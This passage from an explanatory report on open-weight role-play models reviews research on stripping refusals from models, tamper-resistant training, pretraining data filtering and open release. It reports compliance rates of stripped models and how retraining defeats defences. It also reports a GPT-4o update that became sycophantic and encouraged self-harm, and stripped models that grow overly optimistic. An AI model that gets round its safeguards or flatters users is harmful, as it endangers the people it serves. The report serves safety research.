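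At least a quarter of the models behind the 52 websites were running in breach of their licences. A licence is therefore unlikely to keep a character model out of such services.

Some companies also sell access to models whose refusals have been removed. 10a Labs describes one service that paid a well-known producer to remove a model's refusals and also sells an unrestricted role-play model. Hobbyists then made 73 copies of the commissioned model.

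### How complete removal is

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 stripped models and five unmodified ones. The stripped models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the stripped models, from an earlier preprint. GPT-5 judged the answers, and in 299 of 300 cases it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the answer complied.

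Model size made little difference. Some models stripped of refusals complied as often with 14 billion parameters as others did with 70 billion. The unmodified models also varied, and one, a Qwen model trained to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, complied with 39% of the requests. The models that refused almost nothing in the tests by Hu and colleagues were trained in a similar way.

The 80% figure is a poor guide to how dangerous these models are because the requests ranged from phishing scripts to material that Chinese rules restrict, such as a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, which is lawful in most countries. The requests also provide little evidence about sexual fiction.

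Stripped models still refuse some requests. In this test, compliance rose least on requests for biased or discriminatory text. Sokhansanj suggests that people who strip models care less about enabling bias, so their training examples focus on other subjects.

Lin and colleagues reported results by subject, including adult content. They tested 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them on 55 questions from CatQA, five on each of 11 subjects. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 refusal phrases, and had GPT-4o score its harmfulness from 1 to 5.

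| Subject | Answered, with safeguards | Answered, without safeguards | Harm score, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 30% | 89% | 4.64 |
| Fraud and deception | 25% | 79% | 4.47 |
| Hate, insults and violence | 19% | 53% | 4.47 |
| Adult content | 15% | 40% | 3.79 |
| All 11 subjects | 23% | 69% | 4.24 |

The models without safeguards appeared to answer far fewer questions about hate than about fraud, yet their answers on both topics were equally harmful on average. Many of the apparent refusals on hate were therefore probably harmful answers with a disclaimer, which keyword matching counts as refusals.

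Adult content had the lowest rate of answers in both groups and a below-average harm score, so these models may hold back more on this subject. But the result rests on only five questions, so one unusual question could change it a lot. That is too little evidence for a builder to assume that a model with its refusals removed will observe any limit on sexual content.

### Side effects

Removing refusals can also change a model's judgment on tasks where refusal never comes up. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, draft of July 2026) compared the original versions of two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with versions that had their refusals removed. Every version received the same briefings on 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks and had to bet on whether each share price would rise or fall. Each version made five attempts at each decision, or 5,400 bets. The original models never refused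 to bet.

The stripped Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen 7.4 points more often. No version showed any skill at the task, so the extra optimism didn't reflect better judgment. The stripped models also expressed less doubt when they had to admit the weak points of a decision, with words of uncertainty falling from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

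The finding on optimism is stronger than the one on doubt words, because Fafuła registered the optimism prediction before running the test but chose the list of doubt words afterwards. The same producer had stripped both models, so the effect may be specific to that producer's method. The test also didn't involve advising a user. If a stripped companion has the same bias, it might be too encouraging about a plan to live on betting tips, so the sycophancy test is worth repeating on any stripped model.

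Fafuła also had to discard one set of results because the stripped Gemma came with an outdated chat format that garbled its instructions. The effects of the garbling could have been mistaken for effects of the removal. Anyone who compares an altered model with its original should check that both receive exactly the same prompt.

### Building safety into pretraining

Refusals are not always harder to remove from newer models. Young compared five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release, and the number of refusals that survived depended on the pair and the removal method. Developers have therefore tried to make refusals more durable by changing what a model learns in the first place.

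One approach is safety pretraining, which changes the text used to train a model before it is trained as an assistant. Agnihotri and colleagues applied the same simple kind of refusal removal to six small models that differed only in this text. The table shows how the models responded to 50 harmful prompts.

| Pretraining data | Effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Lost refusals |
| Safe text only | Lost refusals |
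| Safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as lessons or warnings | Refused the most before removal, then lost many refusals |
| The same, plus labels marking harmful and safe text | Kept most refusals |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus examples of refusals | Lost fewer refusals |
| All of these together | Kept nearly all refusals |

The model that refused most before removal did not keep the most refusals afterward, so an ordinary refusal test can't show how durable a model's refusals are. Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining several kinds of data spreads safety across many of the model's internal patterns, so that weakening one does less damage, but they did not test this directly.

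All six models had 1.7 billion parameters. The test used only 50 harmful prompts, so the refusal rate of a model that refuses 40 of them has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and small differences between the versions could be due to chance. The paper concludes that training on refusals alone is the easiest protection to remove, but none of the six versions had refusal training as its only safety measure. The closest comparison is the standard SmolLM2, which lost many of its refusals.

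The removal method was also fairly weak. It had no effect on Qwen3, even though some of the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's test were versions of Qwen3 with their refusals removed. Refusals that survived this test might not survive a more determined attempt to remove them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the same safety-pretraining project and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than models pretrained on unfiltered text. Safety pretraining may therefore protect against some kinds of editing but not against retraining.

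### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make later attempts to remove refusals fail. One version simulates such attempts during training and rewards the model for refusing afterwards. In simplified form, the developer minimises

L_task(θ) + λ · L_refusal(θ′),

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for what they become after a simulated attack. The first term is low when the model does ordinary tasks well, the second is low when the attacked copy still refuses, and λ sets the balance between them. The weakness of this approach is that a real attacker may do something the developer did not simulate.

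Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched for the most damaging version of each kind. They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was.

The researchers only counted tampering that lowered a model's score on a knowledge exam by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, they could make some models look dangerous by badly damaging their abilities. When they maximised harm alone, for example, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state might agree to everything while giving little useful help.

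Even with this limit, the researchers raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88. The CRL defence lowered this only to 0.87, and TAR lowered it to 0.76. But the TAR-defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge exam before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. TAR would therefore suit a role-play model poorly, since it gives up a lot of ability for a modest gain in safety.

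The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and the results were much the same. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters had harm scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so their size did not protect them either.

Some defences did better against weak tampering, a short round of retraining in which only a small share of the examples were harmful. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the resulting harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the pretrained Llama-3-8B. Weak tampering resembles the accidental damage done by persona data that contains a few harmful lines. Such defences might help a base model keep its refusals through role-play training, even if they can't stop someone determined to remove them, but no one appears to have tested this.

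Claims about new defences need independent checks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often report defences that resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps (updates to the weights). Ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps.

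Developers seldom publish such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately retraining it to be harmful before release. A role-play builder can run a milder test by training a copy of the finished model on additional harmless dialogue and then repeating the refusal tests. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless training also raised harm scores, so this test could show how well the refusals would survive an ordinary user's changes.

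### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

Removing a model's refusals can only expose information the model has learned. Suppose a user asks two models, each playing a smuggler, for the alarm code of a real warehouse. One model was trained on text containing the code and has learned not to reveal it, while the other's training text did not include it. If someone retrains both to answer everything, the first can give the right code, but the second can only make one up.

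Data filtering is meant to achieve this second kind of safety by removing dangerous material before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on biology with possible links to weapons. They removed every document with at least two terms from a specialist list, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents meant for the last part of training, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text.

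The filtered models knew much less about the target subject and did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this retraining more than ten times as long as models with protections that developers add after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those added protections but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

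Retraining removes refusals easily because it only has to change how a model uses what it already knows. To restore missing knowledge, an attacker also has to find accurate material and teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining this material could be the main obstacle, since someone who can run a hundred training steps can usually run thousands more. They note that the fairly harmless biology datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

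Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. Adding a second protection after pretraining prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when attackers both supplied the passage and retrained the model. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and similar tests of knowledge, on models less capable than the leading ones of their size, so it doesn't show how much a filtered model could help with a real project.

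Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the filter's details. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work from the same year in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other protections. One of the studies it cites, by Rathi and Radford, also found that filtering reduced ability in the target subject more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

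### Whether filtering can work for sexual or abusive writing

Filtering looks much less promising for sexual and abusive content. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering may prevent complex harmful behaviours, such as helping with weapons, better than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

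O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Toxicity and a willingness to comply with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from many kinds of text. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

It also fits what a role-play model has to write. A model needs no secret information to have the fencing master who despises beginners insult a pupil's footwork. It can put the insults together from ordinary words in novels, film scripts and arguments online. A developer who removed all of that text would also remove most of what the model needs to play him. Similarly, the vocabulary of sexual writing also appears in health advice, romance novels and court reports.

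A small amount of later training could also fill the gap left by filtering. RoleBench's examples for a single character were enough to teach a model a recognisable voice. Someone who wanted a filtered model to write explicit scenes could find suitable fiction far more easily than reliable weapons research. No published study appears to have tested how much sexual text a filtered model must be trained on before it writes explicit scenes as readily as an unfiltered one.

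Filtering may still lower how often a model produces such material by default. Casper and colleagues note that developers commonly exclude websites with a lot of adult or toxic content. This might partly explain why even the models without safeguards answered so few of Lin and colleagues' adult-content questions.

Removing too much text from the pretraining data could make a model less safe, however. O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies in which models pretrained on filtered text and then trained to be safe were sometimes easier to trick than models pretrained on unfiltered text. The researchers in those studies suspected that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. A companion model that had never read about harassment might therefore be worse at noticing when its own character was harassing the user.

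Keeping knowledge out of the base model works better against dangerous instructions spoken in character, because these depend on precise knowledge. If the base model never learned how to make a poison, role-play training can't make a poisoner character reveal a working method. The character might still confidently invent one, which could also be dangerous, so the builder should train the model to refuse as well.

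Developers must keep sexual material involving minors out of training data, whatever the effect on the durability of refusals, but a model trained without it may still write such content.

### The case for open release

If no known method can stop a determined person from removing an open-weight model's refusals, should developers release such models? Casper and colleagues give two main arguments for release: open weights let many more people do research, and they keep power over AI from gathering in a few companies. The release of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Much of what is known about refusal also comes from experiments on models' internal activity, which outsiders can't run without the weights.

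Role-play users have another reason to want these models. They can keep their conversations private by running a companion at home, and no company can change its character overnight, as the company behind Replika did to its users' companions.

The main reply is that a release can't be undone. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could return to the previous version because GPT-4o ran on its own computers. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Nor would a developer be able to withdraw a published companion model with the same faults.

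Defenders of open release could answer that thousands of stripped models already exist, so one more makes little difference. This argument is fairly good for a role-play model built on a public base, since anyone who wants a compliant character can already train one from a stripped version of that base. It is much weaker for a new base model that contains dangerous knowledge earlier models lacked. The developer of such a model has more reason to filter its training data or keep the weights private.

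Builders are still responsible for keeping refusals intact, because many people use models without modifying them. The uploads in Sokhansanj's count had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, while one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million. Downloads aren't the same as users, but these figures suggest that stripped models account for a small part of open-weight use. A refusal that an expert can remove still protects people who never try to remove it, such as a lonely user whose AI companion has begun to agree with everything.

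Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can find problems while they still control access. A role-play builder could first run the character as a hosted service for some months, with age checks and a filter, and read the conversations that users agree to share. If the character starts pressing users for sex or praising their bad ideas, the builder can retrain it before publishing the weights, which can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them.
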